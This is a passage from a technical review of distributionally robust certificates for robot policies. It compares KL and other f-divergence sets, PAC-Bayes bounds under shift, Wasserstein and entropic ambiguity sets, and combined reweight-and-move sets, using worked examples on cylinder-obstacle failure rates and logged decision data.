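Total variation limits how much probability can move but not where it moves, so the certified bound on failure probability can never fall below the radius, even if the robot is improved or tested more thoroughly. Chi-square penalizes large density ratios most heavily, so it gives the lowest bounds for rare failures. KL is in between, but it still allows a one-in-a-million failure to become 10,000 times as common, so certifying very rare failures with KL requires a much smaller radius.

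Researchers sometimes replace KL with chi-square to make a calculation easier. *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025) estimates the worst performance of humanoid walking policies within a KL radius $k$ before choosing which ones to try on a real robot. It makes the problem convex by requiring the chi-square divergence, instead of KL, to be at most $k$. Since KL never exceeds chi-square, the chi-square set lies inside the KL set but leaves out some of its distributions. For the cylinders, the worst case is 10.3% with a chi-square radius of 0.0819 and 14.9% with the same KL radius. The approximation may be good enough for choosing between policies, but its result is not a certificate for the KL set.

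The order of the arguments also affects how KL treats rare outcomes. Kuhn and colleagues list the reversed KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$, separately because its $f$ grows only linearly, so it can stay finite when $Q$ includes outcomes that have zero probability under $P$. With a reversed radius of $r$, $Q$ can put up to $1-e^{-r}$ of its probability on these outcomes. For the cylinders, where the reversed divergence is 0.0816 nats, this is 7.8%. But the reversed divergence is infinite if $Q$ gives zero probability to any outcome that has positive probability under $P$.

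### A robust certificate for learned robot policies

The calculations so far assume that the engineer knows the failure rate under $P$. In practice, the engineer has to estimate it from a finite number of environments, usually the same ones used to train the policy. PAC-Bayes theory (PAC is "probably approximately correct") addresses both problems. Majumdar and Goldstein applied it to robot control in 2018, and Majumdar and colleagues added distribution shift in the 2020 extended version.

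Their certificate covers a distribution over policies, from which the robot draws one at random. Building it takes three steps:

1. Before seeing any data, the engineer chooses a prior $\mu_0$ over policies. In the study's basic obstacle experiment, the prior gives equal probability to 50 steering rules.
2. The engineer draws $N$ environments independently from $P$ and simulates the policies in them.
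3. An optimizer chooses a posterior $\mu$, which favours policies with few collisions. It can use the data in any way.

Let $\hat C$ be the average cost under $\mu$ in the $N$ sampled environments, and $C_P$ the expected cost in new environments from $P$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the sampling,

$$\mathrm{kl}(\hat C\,\|\,C_P)\le \varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\mu_0)+\log(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{N}.$$

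The KL divergence in $\varepsilon$ measures how far training has moved the distribution over policies from its prior, while $B$ limits the shift in the distribution of environments. A posterior that puts all its weight on one of 50 policies has a KL divergence of 3.9 nats from the uniform prior. With 10,000 environments and 99% confidence, $\varepsilon$ is then only 0.0014 nats.

To allow for a shift, Majumdar and colleagues start from the Donsker-Varadhan inequality, which needs the average of $e^C$ under $P$. The engineer can't observe that average directly. However, the rescaled cost $(e^C-1)/(e-1)$ also lies between 0 and 1, so the PAC-Bayes bound applies to it too. Using Pinsker's inequality for the sampling error gives, for every $Q$ within $B$ nats of $P$,

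$$C_Q\le B+\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim\mu}\big[e^{C(\pi;E_i)}\big]+(e-1)\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}\Big).$$

The optimizer minimizes this expression, but the reported certificate comes from a tighter calculation that inverts the binary KL twice. It first finds the largest $C_P$ consistent with the sample, then the largest $C_Q$ for which $\mathrm{kl}(C_Q\,\|\,C_P)\le B$. For example, the ordinary certificate with 10,000 environments bounds the training failure rate at 6.6%. The largest failure rate within 0.0819 nats of 6.6% is 18.7%, close to the study's reported robust certificate of 18.5%.

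These are the results at 99% confidence for the shift from the training radii to uniform test radii. The measured rates come from 100,000 simulated environments.

| Training environments | Certified failure rate, any shift within 0.0819 nats | Measured failure rate, uniform test radii | Certified failure rate, no shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.276 | 0.081 | 0.107 |
| 1,000 | 0.238 | 0.080 | 0.089 |
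| 5,000 | 0.197 | 0.082 | 0.070 |
| 10,000 | 0.185 | 0.080 | 0.066 |

All four robust certificates hold for the test distribution, and none is vacuous. But even the best bound is more than twice the measured failure rate, and more data can't close most of the gap. If the policy's training failure rate is 5.6%, as measured for an ordinary policy trained on 10,000 environments, the robust bound would still be about 17% even with a perfect estimate of that rate. This gap remains because the uniform test distribution is far from the worst one in the set. Raising the failure rate from about 5.5% to 8% requires a KL divergence of only 0.005 nats, while the environments have shifted by 0.0819 nats.

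The experiment gives less evidence about whether robust training produces a better policy. The robust policies did about as well on the test distribution as policies trained there directly, which failed in 7.9% to 8.3% of environments. But Majumdar and colleagues' table has no test result for an ordinary policy trained on the original radii, so it can't show whether robust training helped. There is also a reason not to expect an advantage when the cost is always 0 or 1. In that case $e^C=1+(e-1)C$, so the robust expression is an increasing function of the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound, and minimizing either one selects the same posterior.

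Outside PAC-Bayes too, any f-divergence gives two policies with the same failure rate under $P$ the same worst case, even if one fails only among the thickest cylinders and the other in scattered situations unrelated to thickness. An f-divergence can change the ranking of policies only if it is applied to finer information, such as a graded cost or a separate failure rate for each type of floor. Herceg and Antunes (2026) make a related objection in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, that the 2020 bound's allowance for shift is a constant independent of the controller.

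### PAC-Bayes certificates since 2020

Later work has extended PAC-Bayes to more kinds of robots, though much of it does not address distribution shift. *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning* (2020) gave guarantees with 99% confidence for policies that grasp mugs, push boxes and navigate homes, and the grasping and pushing policies worked on real hardware without further training. Hsu and colleagues used PAC-Bayes control to certify policies for a four-legged robot and tested it in real indoor spaces, according to the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

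The standard bound requires independent samples, but in reinforcement learning, successive observations along a trajectory depend on each other. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (Sun, Bilaloglu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the bound therefore can't be applied directly to data that a moving robot collects. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2025) handles the dependence through the mixing time, which is how long a process takes to become nearly independent of its past. It obtains non-vacuous certificates for Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used learning algorithm. Majumdar and colleagues avoid the dependence by treating each whole environment as one independent sample.

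Other researchers use the theory mainly to train better policies. *PAC-DP* (2026) turns a PAC-Bayes bound into a training objective for diffusion policies, which generate a robot's actions by gradually removing noise. In simulated tasks and on a Franka arm, the resulting policies succeeded more often than standard ones, particularly with little data. The bound applies to the training loss, so the evidence about task success comes from the experiments.

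Two recent papers remove restrictions of the 2020 method for linear systems. Herceg and Antunes allow unbounded costs and replace the KL allowance with a Wasserstein one that depends on the controller. In their simulation, the deployment disturbances had a different mean from the training ones. The ordinary PAC-Bayes bound was too low at every sample size, while the robust bound held. They chose a shift inside the certified radius, so the test illustrates the theorem but doesn't show that the radius is realistic for a physical robot.

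The simulation also shows that KL divergence and Wasserstein distance measure the same shift differently. The disturbances had a standard deviation of 0.02 in each coordinate, and the Wasserstein radius was 0.08. Moving the mean by the full 0.08 would give a KL divergence of 8 nats, which would make the KL certificate for the cylinders vacuous.

*PAC-Bayesian Certificates for Quadratic Closed-Loop Control* (Herceg, 2026) extends the theory to squared costs, which are standard in control engineering. Because these costs are convex in the closed-loop response, Herceg can also certify a single controller built from the posterior's average response, so the robot doesn't have to draw a controller at random. This certificate assumes that disturbances have the same distribution in deployment as in training.

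### When reweighting is a good model of the shift

KL works well when the robot will meet familiar conditions in new proportions, as when a warehouse may have more wet floors in winter or a delivery route may include more narrow doorways. For these shifts, a KL certificate can be much tighter than a Wasserstein one. A 1-Wasserstein ball needs a radius of 11 cm to contain the uniform test radii. Under the illustrative rule, the worst distribution in that ball gives a failure rate of about 45%, against 15% for KL. The Wasserstein rate is higher because the ball also contains distributions in which many cylinders grow just enough to cause a failure.

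KL divergence is also convenient when a simulator draws its parameters from known densities. If a simulator draws a friction coefficient from a Gaussian with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.1, lowering the mean to 0.55 gives a KL divergence of 0.125 nats. KL divergences add across independent parameters, so an engineer can calculate how much each parameter contributes to the total. But the simulator supplies only one of the two densities. *Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026), a study of robots that catch objects, bounds the real-world cost using a sampling error and a transfer error, and the transfer error depends on the unknown distribution of physical parameters in the real world. Someone has to measure or bound that distribution before the certificate can apply to the real robot.

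When the engineer knows part of the shift, *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information* (Sutter, Krause and Kuhn) suggests choosing the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from $P$ among those that agree with what is known. Suppose a site survey shows that the average cylinder radius will be 0.60 m instead of 0.49 m. The chosen distribution multiplies the training density by an exponential function of the radius, and its KL divergence from $P$ is 0.075 nats. The robot's failure rate under this distribution is 8.6%, which is a reasonable central estimate of the shift's effect but lower than the 10% under the uniform distribution with the same average.

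Sutter and colleagues then put a reversed KL ball around this distribution to allow for sampling error, and keep only distributions that agree with the known facts. The guarantee is for the chosen distribution, so it covers the real site only if that distribution is the right one.

The strongest argument for f-divergences applies when conditions have no natural distance between them. Yan and colleagues say that Wasserstein distances describe non-geometric shifts poorly, such as changes in label frequencies or in the transition probabilities of a decision process. For floor types, using a Wasserstein distance requires choosing a number for how far "wet" is from "oily", and any number may be hard to defend. In their experiments, none of which involved a robot, the KL method did better than specialized methods and other distributionally robust methods on changed label frequencies, rare classes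 and fair data compression.

For a fixed list of conditions whose frequencies may change moderately, KL is usually a better choice than a 1-Wasserstein distance that treats every pair of different conditions as equally far apart. Equal distances spare the engineer from deciding how far apart the conditions are, but they make the 1-Wasserstein distance a multiple of total variation, which allows even a condition that never occurred in testing to become common.

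### When it is the wrong model

A KL-based certificate does not cover a condition that is absent from the nominal distribution, such as a glass door if no test environment has one. Yan and colleagues mention that the usual remedy is Laplace smoothing, which gives every listed outcome some probability in the nominal distribution. The KL divergence is not very sensitive to how much. If nothing else changes, a site where 5% of environments have glass doors is 0.15 nats away when 0.1% of the nominal environments have them, and 0.49 nats away when one in a million do. But the robot also has to be tested with glass doors, because otherwise the engineer has no failure rate to reweight.

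The same physical push produces a larger KL divergence on a more precise robot. If the disturbance is Gaussian, a constant push of 1 cm per step is a shift of only 0.001 nats when the standard deviation is 22 cm, but 0.5 nats when it is 1 cm and 50 nats when it is 1 mm. The divergence is infinite if there is no noise, or if the noise affects only some of the state's coordinates and the push acts on another. The certificate therefore becomes useless as the robot becomes more repeatable. This is a particular problem for controllers that plan with a KL set at every step, since many models of robot motion are nearly deterministic.

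KL also ignores how far an outcome moves. In the worst case for the cylinders, the thinnest ones lose the same fraction of their probability as those just below the 1.0 m threshold, and all of that probability goes to cylinders that cause failures. An engineer who knows that wear or measurement error can change each radius by only a few millimetres can't encode that limit in a KL set. The set excludes some tiny changes in thickness and includes large ones that could never happen.

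## Using a Wasserstein distance

A Wasserstein ball limits how far environments can shift but not in which direction, so it covers unseen conditions that a KL ball excludes. However, small shifts across a failure threshold can raise the certified failure rate far above the rate the robot is likely to have in practice.

### What the set contains

A 1-Wasserstein ball with a radius of 1 cm around the training distribution contains the distribution in which every cylinder is 1 cm thicker. It also contains distributions in which a tenth of the cylinders are 10 cm thicker, or one in a hundred is a metre thicker, because the ball's radius limits only the average movement. If the engineer knows that no cylinder at the site has a radius above 1.2 m, restricting the possible environments accordingly removes some of these distributions. This cannot raise the bound and may lower it.

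A Wasserstein certificate, unlike a KL certificate, requires the robot's cost in environments that nobody has sampled. A simulator can supply it if the environment has only a few parameters. Otherwise the engineer has to assume a limit on how quickly the cost changes with the environment.

### Finding the worst movement

Let $t\ge 0$ be a price per unit of distance, and define

$$\varphi_t(x)=\sup_y\,[\,c(y)-t\,d(x,y)\,].$$

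This is the highest cost an adversary can reach by moving environment $x$, after subtracting the price of the move. If a shifted environment $E$ came from the nominal environment $E'$, the definition gives $c(E)\le t\,d(E,E')+\varphi_t(E')$. Averaging both sides over the cheapest transport plan gives, for every $Q$ in the ball,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c]\;\le\; t\,W_1(Q,P)+\mathbb{E}_P[\varphi_t]\;\le\; t\rho+\mathbb{E}_P[\varphi_t].$$

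The lowest value over all prices is also a valid bound. According to Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, it is exact if the cost is bounded below and leaving an environment unchanged is free:

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_1(Q,P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[c]=\inf_{t\ge0}\Big\{t\rho+\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\sup_y\,\big(c(y)-t\,d(x,y)\big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

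As with KL, the search is over one number instead of all distributions. But each nominal environment $x$ now needs its own search for the worst $y$, which takes most of the computation.

If the cost has a Lipschitz constant $L$, the search becomes unnecessary. At the price $t=L$, a move never gains more than it costs, so $\varphi_L(x)=c(x)$ and

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c]\le \mathbb{E}_P[c]+L\rho .$$

For example, if the average cost is 0.10 and the cost changes by at most 0.5 per metre, a shift of 0.11 m raises the average to at most 0.155.

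*Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde et al., 2026) builds a certificate for neural networks on this bound. It sets $L$ to the Lipschitz constant of the loss times a proved upper limit on the network's Lipschitz constant. The proof has a gap, because it compares the losses at two inputs as if both inputs had the same distribution of correct answers. For example, a network that always gives the same output has a Lipschitz constant of zero, so the formula implies that its error rate can't rise, but it does rise when the inputs move to a region where that output is usually wrong. For a robot, the equivalent mistake would be to bound only the policy network's Lipschitz constant. $L$ has to describe the cost of the whole run, including how the environment affects the motion.

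### Failures and the margin around them

A failure indicator jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the failure region, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. The failure probability can still be bounded because the Wasserstein radius limits how much probability mass can move to distant environments.

Choose a margin $m$, and suppose that a shifted environment causes a failure. Then either the nominal environment it came from was already within $m$ of failure, or it moved at least $m$. The average move is at most $\rho$, so by Markov's inequality at most a share $\rho/m$ of environments can move that far. Therefore

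$$Q(\text{failure})\le P(\text{within } m \text{ of failure})+\frac{\rho}{m},$$

where environments that already fail count as within $m$.

A more careful version replaces the failure indicator's jump with a ramp that equals 1 in the failure region and falls linearly to 0 at distance $m$ from it. The ramp is never below the indicator and its Lipschitz constant is $1/m$, so the failure rate under $Q$ is at most the ramp's average under $P$ plus $\rho/m$. With $t=1/m$, this bound is the dual for the failure indicator, so minimizing it over the margin $m$ gives the exact worst-case failure rate.

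The robot fails when a cylinder's radius exceeds 1.0 m. The smallest Wasserstein ball that contains the uniform distribution of test radii has a radius of 0.110 m.

| Margin $m$ | Training environments within $m$ of failure | $\rho/m$ | Simple bound | Ramp bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 21.8% | 43.9% | 65.7% | 56.5% |
| 0.35 m | 30.4% | 31.4% | 61.7% | 47.8% |
| 0.50 m | 44.7% | 22.0% | 66.7% | 44.7% |

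The exact worst-case failure rate over the Wasserstein ball is 44.7%, compared with 14.9% over the smallest KL ball that contains the same test distribution. The 44.7% includes the 4.4% of cylinders that already cause failures. The other 40.3% have radii between 0.50 m and 1.0 m, and moving them just past the failure threshold takes 0.27 m on average. This uses the ball's whole radius, since $0.403\times0.27$ is about 0.11. The certificate becomes vacuous at a Wasserstein radius of 0.51 m, the average distance from a training cylinder to the failure region.

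Small balls also raise the worst-case failure rate considerably. The adversary starts with the cylinders nearest the threshold, so the added failure rate grows roughly with the square root of the radius. A ball of radius 1 mm raises the worst case from 4.4% to about 7.8%.

Unlike an f-divergence, a Wasserstein distance can distinguish two policies with the same nominal failure rate. Suppose another policy fails only when the cylinder radius is below 0.116 m, perhaps because its sensor misses thin obstacles. It also fails in 4.4% of training environments, but many more training cylinders lie just outside its failure region. Within a 1 cm Wasserstein ball, its failure rate can reach 23%, compared with 16% for the original policy. Robust training can therefore favor a policy whose failures are far from common environments.

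#### The same ratio in a reachable-set guarantee

Pantazis and Chong (2026), in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, use the margin argument for whole trajectories. They fit a region for each time step to recorded runs, after allowing each recorded trajectory to move by up to $R$. Their method counts how many recorded trajectories determine the regions or fall outside them. From this count it calculates a limit $\bar\epsilon$ on the probability that a new trajectory leaves the regions after a perturbation of up to $R$. If the distribution of trajectories then shifts by at most $\tilde\mu$ in $W_1$, the probability of leaving is at most

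$$\bar\epsilon+\frac{\tilde\mu}{R}.$$

This is the simple bound with $R$ as the margin. A larger $R$ reduces the extra term, but the regions must then either grow or exclude more of the perturbed trajectories.

They tested the result on a simulated two-dimensional system over 25 steps. Each of five experiments used 1,000 trajectories for fitting, and 3,000 test trajectories came from distributions with slightly different means and about 5% more spread. The measured rate at which trajectories left the set stayed below the bound for balls, ellipsoids and zonotopes (polygons with parallel opposite sides). However, the shift bound was 0.0243, so if the perturbation limit was 0.03, as in their earlier experiment, the extra term alone is 0.81, which makes the bound easy to stay below.

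### The order of the distance

For a $p$-Wasserstein ball, the dual uses $\rho^p$ and $d^p$ in place of $\rho$ and $d$, and the extra term in the simple failure bound becomes $(\rho/m)^p$. A larger $p$ penalizes long moves more heavily, which can change the certificate greatly. Each ball in this table is just large enough to contain the uniform test radii.

| Order | Radius of the ball | Worst failure rate |
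|---|---|---|
| $p=1$ | 0.110 m | 45% |
| $p=2$ | 0.117 m | 32% |
| $p=\infty$ | 0.153 m | 14% |

With $W_\infty$, the worst case is slightly below the KL figure of 15%. $W_\infty$ limits each cylinder's move separately, so the adversary can't move some cylinders further by leaving others alone.

$W_\infty$ is therefore the right choice if physical knowledge limits how far every environment can move, as when manufacturing tolerances limit the size of a part. Its weakness is that the radius has to cover the longest move, however rare. If one environment in a thousand moves by an extra 0.5 m, $W_1$ grows by at most 0.5 mm, while $W_\infty$ may grow by the full 0.5 m. Certificates based on calibration runs can address this with Lévy-Prokhorov sets, which let a small share of outcomes move any distance.

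### Fixing the price instead of the radius

When the cost comes from a neural network, searching for the worst $y$ can be difficult because the function may have many peaks. Sinha and colleagues avoid this by fixing a high enough price in advance. With half the squared distance as the ground cost, the search is

$$\sup_y\Big[c(y)-\frac t2\|y-x\|^2\Big].$$

Suppose the gradient of $c$ changes by at most $S$ per unit distance. The cost can then curve upwards by at most $S$, while subtracting the penalty adds a downward curvature of $t$. If $t>S$, the cost minus the penalty is strictly concave and has a single peak, which gradient ascent can find. This condition requires a smooth cost, but a network with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through) has kinks, so in general no finite $S$ exists for it.

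The penalized result also gives a certificate that, for any shifted distribution $Q$, the expected cost is at most $\tfrac t2W_2(Q,P)^2$ plus the average value of the search under $P$. Computing that average once therefore gives a bound for every radius, much as the Donsker-Varadhan inequality does for KL.

However, a penalty $t$ large enough to make the search easy may be too large for a useful bound. For the $W_2$ ball of 0.117 m, the first term of the bound is $0.0069\,t$, which exceeds 1 when $t$ is above 145. A smooth cost that rises from 0 to 1 over a width $w$ must have $S$ of at least $4/w^2$. If the rise happens within 16 cm, the condition $t>S$ requires $t$ to be above 145, and the certificate is vacuous. The method is therefore best suited to small shifts and costs that change gradually. With a smaller penalty, training with gradient ascent may still produce a good policy, but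 the ascent can miss the worst perturbation and so underestimate the bound.

### A comparison on logged decisions

Shen and Zavlanos (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, describe a robot that crosses varied terrain. The robot observes the percentages of sand, gravel, mud and rock, then chooses a pretrained gait, such as rapid stepping for mud or a slower, energy-saving gait for flat ground. It incurs a cost for using energy or falling. This is a contextual bandit, a problem in which a learner sees a context, picks one action and observes only that action's cost. An engineer wants to use logs from an old gait-selection rule to evaluate a new one for a site with different terrain.

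Either the mix of terrains or the cost of a gait on a given terrain may shift. The method therefore puts one ambiguity set around the distribution of contexts and another around the distribution of costs for each context and action. It solves the cost problems separately and uses their worst values as inputs to the context problem.

The terrain problem illustrates the method, but the numbers that Shen, Xu and Zavlanos (2023) report in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* come from the International Stroke Trial, which has records for 19,435 patients. The two actions were giving both aspirin and heparin or giving neither. The cost counted events such as another stroke within 14 days and added 3 for a death. To create a shift, they removed from the training data half the patients who were not fully conscious, leaving 4,340. They used decision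 trees to estimate the average cost for each context and action.

They then bounded the cost of choosing between the treatments at random, which was 0.28 in the training data and 0.38 in the test data. Their KL baseline was Factored DRO, an existing method that also treats contexts and costs separately.

| Method and radii | Smallest radius | Middle radius | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL: 0.01, 0.1 and 1 nats | 0.30 | 0.374 | 0.74 |
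| Wasserstein, observed contexts only: 0.03, 0.05 and 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Wasserstein, smoothed: 0.03, 0.05 and 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 1.05 |

All the Wasserstein values are above the test cost, while two of the three KL values are below it. Shen and colleagues count this against KL, but the radii are not comparable. The middle KL value is 0.006 below the test cost, and the smallest Wasserstein value is about 40% above it. A KL radius slightly above 0.1 would probably have given the tightest valid bound in the table.

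The shift is also a pure reweighting. If a share $s$ of the test population is not fully conscious, removing half of that group from training gives a KL divergence of $s\log2+\log(1-s/2)$, which never exceeds 0.06 nats. A radius of 0.1 therefore contains the shift between the two populations, so the small miss must come from something else, such as errors in the estimated costs or contexts missing from the sample.

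Shen and colleagues also trained selection rules against each set. These rules had lower worst-case costs than random treatment (0.54 versus 0.59 for the smallest smoothed Wasserstein set). But they don't report the trained rules' costs on the test patients, so we can't tell from the experiment which distance gives better decisions.

#### The argument against KL

Shen and colleagues argue for the Wasserstein distance partly because the KL divergence between two finite samples is usually infinite when many contexts are possible, since the samples rarely contain exactly the same ones. The Wasserstein distance between two halves of the training data was finite and gave the radius of 0.03. That distance measures only sampling variation, and they say the radius should be larger to allow for a real shift.

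They also object that KL ignores geometry. In one of their examples, two patient populations are both 0.21 from the nominal one in KL, but their Wasserstein distances, with squared difference as the ground cost, are 2.07 and 1.42. But the more distant population is the healthier one, so a larger Wasserstein distance doesn't mean a harder environment either.

Their strongest evidence is a small numerical example in which each set is just large enough to contain the test distribution. Outcomes are 51 evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 10, and the cost is the square of the outcome. The true test cost is 35.58, the KL bound is 49.84 and the Wasserstein bound is 43.36. When they move the largest outcome from 10 to 12, the KL bound rises to 53.07 because distributions in the KL set can put more weight on this outlier. The Wasserstein bound rises only to 43.72 because moving other outcomes that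 far adds a lot to the Wasserstein distance.

This reverses the result for the cylinders, where KL gives the lower of the two bounds. The difference probably comes from the cost function. A squared cost rises gradually, so a short move adds little to it, while a short move across a failure threshold changes the cost from 0 to 1. So Wasserstein sets are more attractive for energy use or tracking error than for collision rates.

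#### What the Wasserstein calculation costs

KL needs one cost per sample and a search over a single number. For the stroke data, even measuring the Wasserstein distance between two halves of the training set required a linear program with about 100 million variables. Shen and colleagues solved a smaller version, which they say gives an upper bound on the distance. They also simplified the separate worst-case cost calculation by considering only contexts in the training data. This can miss worse contexts, so it gives a lower bound on the true worst case.

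Their other method replaces the inner maximum over the list of contexts $\mathcal X$ with a smooth average,

$$\frac1\eta\log\Big(\frac1{|\mathcal X|}\sum_{y\in\mathcal X}e^{\eta(c(y)-t\,d(x,y))}\Big),$$

which is below the maximum by at most $\log|\mathcal X|/\eta$. With 10,000 contexts, keeping this error below 0.01 takes an $\eta$ of about 920. A certificate has to add the error back.

Shen and colleagues measure the computation needed to train a policy to accuracy $\delta$ in cost evaluations, not run time. In a simplified convex case, smoothing reduces the count from about $|\mathcal X|/\delta^2$ to $|\mathcal X|/\delta$. Sampling contexts at random makes the count independent of $|\mathcal X|$, at about $1/\delta^3$. For 10,000 contexts and an accuracy of 0.01, the three counts are roughly 100 million, 1 million and 1 million, ignoring constants. For non-convex problems, which include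 most neural policies, the sampling method needs about $1/\delta^6$ evaluations, or a trillion at $\delta = 0.01$, and finds only a point where the gradient is nearly zero.

Their statistical guarantee is also hard to use with so many contexts. If 10,000 contexts are equally likely and the logged rule chooses each of two actions half the time, the theorem requires more than ten billion samples for 95% confidence. A terrain classifier with a dozen categories would need far fewer.

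### When small distances are misleading

#### Loose Lipschitz constants

The simplest Lipschitz bound for a neural network multiplies together each layer's largest stretching factor. If each of ten layers can stretch a difference by a factor of 2, the product is 1,024, even if no input direction is stretched by a factor of 2 in every layer. With $L = 1{,}024$, a shift of 1 mm adds 1.02 to the cost bound.

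Gokavarapu and colleagues recommend limits that hold over the relevant range of inputs, calculated by replacing each ReLU unit with a simpler set of possible outputs. For a unit whose input lies between $-1$ and 3, this relaxation allows any output up to 0.75 at an input of 0, where the true output is 0. The limit is safe because the relaxed set includes the true output, though the errors can build up across layers. Exact verification avoids these errors, but its computing time grows exponentially with the number of ReLU units in the worst case.

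For a robot with few environment parameters, it's often better to search around each sampled environment in a simulator than to use a network's Lipschitz constant. The margin bound needs only an estimate of how often a nominal environment lies within $m$ of failure, which the engineer can get from this search. The search has to be exhaustive or come with a proof, because not finding a failure doesn't show that none exists.

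#### Contact

When a foot touches the ground or a gripper closes on an edge, a tiny change can turn success into failure. This rules out the Lipschitz bound, but the margin bound still works if failures occupy a few compact regions.

Scattered failures are much worse. Suppose the robot fails on cylinders whose radii fall in bands 1 mm wide, spaced 10 cm apart. It then fails in only about 1% of environments, but the average distance to a failure is about 2.5 cm. A 1-Wasserstein ball with a radius of that distance allows every run to fail. A KL ball of 0.0819 nats allows only 7% to fail, because KL doesn't depend on how close the other cylinders are to the bands. One remedy is to define the shift on a measured score, such as foot clearance or grasp force margin. Another is to use an entropic set, which penalizes moving cylinders so precisely into narrow bands.

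#### Camera images

For images, Euclidean distance between pixel values is often a poor measure of how much a change matters to the robot. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1, raising them all by 0.02 moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 7.8. Turning 20 pixels from black to white moves it about the same distance, and could hide a distant pedestrian. A ball that allows a slight change in lighting may therefore also allow obstacles to disappear.

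Neural networks also make errors after small, carefully chosen changes to most images, so nearly every image may lie within a small distance $m$ of failure. It's usually better to define the set over scene parameters, such as the lamp's position or the camera's height, and generate the images with a renderer. The certificate then covers only what the renderer can reproduce.

#### The choice of ground cost

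When an environment has two kinds of parameter, the engineer has to decide how to weight them in the ground cost. If the ground cost is the difference in cylinder radius in metres plus the difference in friction coefficient, a Wasserstein radius of 0.11 allows the average friction coefficient to fall by up to 0.11. Multiplying the friction term by ten reduces this to 0.011. The Wasserstein radius therefore means little unless the ground cost is also stated. The engineer can choose the weights using physical knowledge or data about the task.

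### Sets that make precise moves expensive

Entropic sets, also called Sinkhorn sets, add a KL penalty to the transport plan. Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick, in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, compare each plan $\gamma$ with a reference plan $\gamma_\sigma$ that adds Gaussian noise of size $\sigma$ to every nominal outcome. Their regularized distance is

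$$W_{2,\tau}^2(P,Q)=\inf_\gamma\Big\{\mathbb{E}_\gamma\big[\tfrac12\|x-y\|^2\big]+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\gamma\,\|\,\gamma_\sigma)\Big\}.$$

A plan that sends all the probability to one exact point now has an infinite penalty, because Gaussian noise has zero probability of landing exactly there. In the example with narrow failure bands, noise of several centimetres lands in a band about 1% of the time. Moving a cylinder into a band with certainty therefore adds a penalty of $\tau$ times about $\log100=4.6$ nats to the distance. The penalty reduces the influence of failures that only a precise change can trigger.

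If the penalty is instead part of the worst-case objective, with weight $\varepsilon$, the dual replaces the search for the worst $y$ with

$$\varepsilon\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mathcal N(x,\sigma^2)}\Big[\exp\Big(\frac{c(y)-\tfrac t2\|x-y\|^2}{\varepsilon}\Big)\Big]$$

when $y$ can take any value. An engineer can estimate this by simulating random perturbations, without gradients. But a finite sample may miss rare, costly perturbations, so a certificate also needs a bound on the sampling error.

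The entropy-regularized set can leave out the nominal distribution $P$, because the regularized distance from $P$ to itself need not be zero. Azizian and colleagues' guarantee for the original population therefore bounds the loss after the Gaussian noise has perturbed each outcome, which may be close to the true loss if $\sigma$ is small. Their theorems also assume twice-differentiable losses, which excludes a collision indicator. An entropic certificate is reasonable when real shifts have some natural randomness, but not when someone may place an obstacle deliberately.

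### Sets that reweight and move

Many real shifts change both the frequencies of familiar conditions and the conditions themselves. Birrell and Shen study a family of distances for this case, which first reweight $P$ into an intermediate distribution $\nu$ and then move $\nu$ to $Q$:

$$D_f^c(Q\,\|\,P)=\inf_{\nu}\big\{D_f(\nu\,\|\,P)+C(\nu,Q)\big\}.$$

Here $C$ is the least average transport cost. For KL and a radius $r$, the worst case is

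$$\inf_{t>0}\Big\{tr+t\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\varphi_t/t}\big]\Big\}.$$

This is the KL dual with each environment's cost $c$ replaced by $\varphi_t$, its worst cost after paying for movement.

The transport cost can be zero for moves up to a limit and infinite beyond it. The set then allows $r$ nats of reweighting, followed by moving each environment by at most that limit. This is a simple way to certify the test distribution in which every cylinder is 5 mm thicker, which no KL ball around the training distribution contains.

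Of the training cylinders, 4.7% lie within 5 mm of the failure threshold or beyond it. Reweighting by 0.0819 nats can raise this share to 15.4%, which is the certified failure rate. The actual failure rate on the test distribution is 10.5%. A 1-Wasserstein ball just large enough to contain that distribution allows a rate of 46%. A $W_\infty$ ball allows only 14.7%, but it needs a radius of 158 mm because it treats the change in frequencies as movement too. The combined set limits movement to 5 mm. It also works for floor types, where the engineer can let the frequencies of dry, wet and oily floors change and let friction vary slightly within each type.

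If moves are penalized gradually instead of capped at a fixed limit, reweighting and movement count toward the same radius. The engineer then has to choose how many nats of reweighting are equivalent to a centimetre of movement, which may be hard to justify. Birrell and Shen prove that the worst-case loss estimated from samples approaches the true one for classification problems with a finite set of labels. They also report earlier experiments in which adding reweighting to adversarial training improved classifiers. Neither the proof nor the experiments yet cover robots acting over time.

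Shen and Zavlanos use the same kind of dual to handle corrupted data. If 10% of a robot's logs contain sensor faults, moving them back to sensible values may require a Wasserstein ball with a large radius. Removing them by reweighting requires a divergence of only $\log(1/0.9)=0.105$ nats. The adversary could still move good data towards the faulty values, so the method also needs a function that penalizes outliers.

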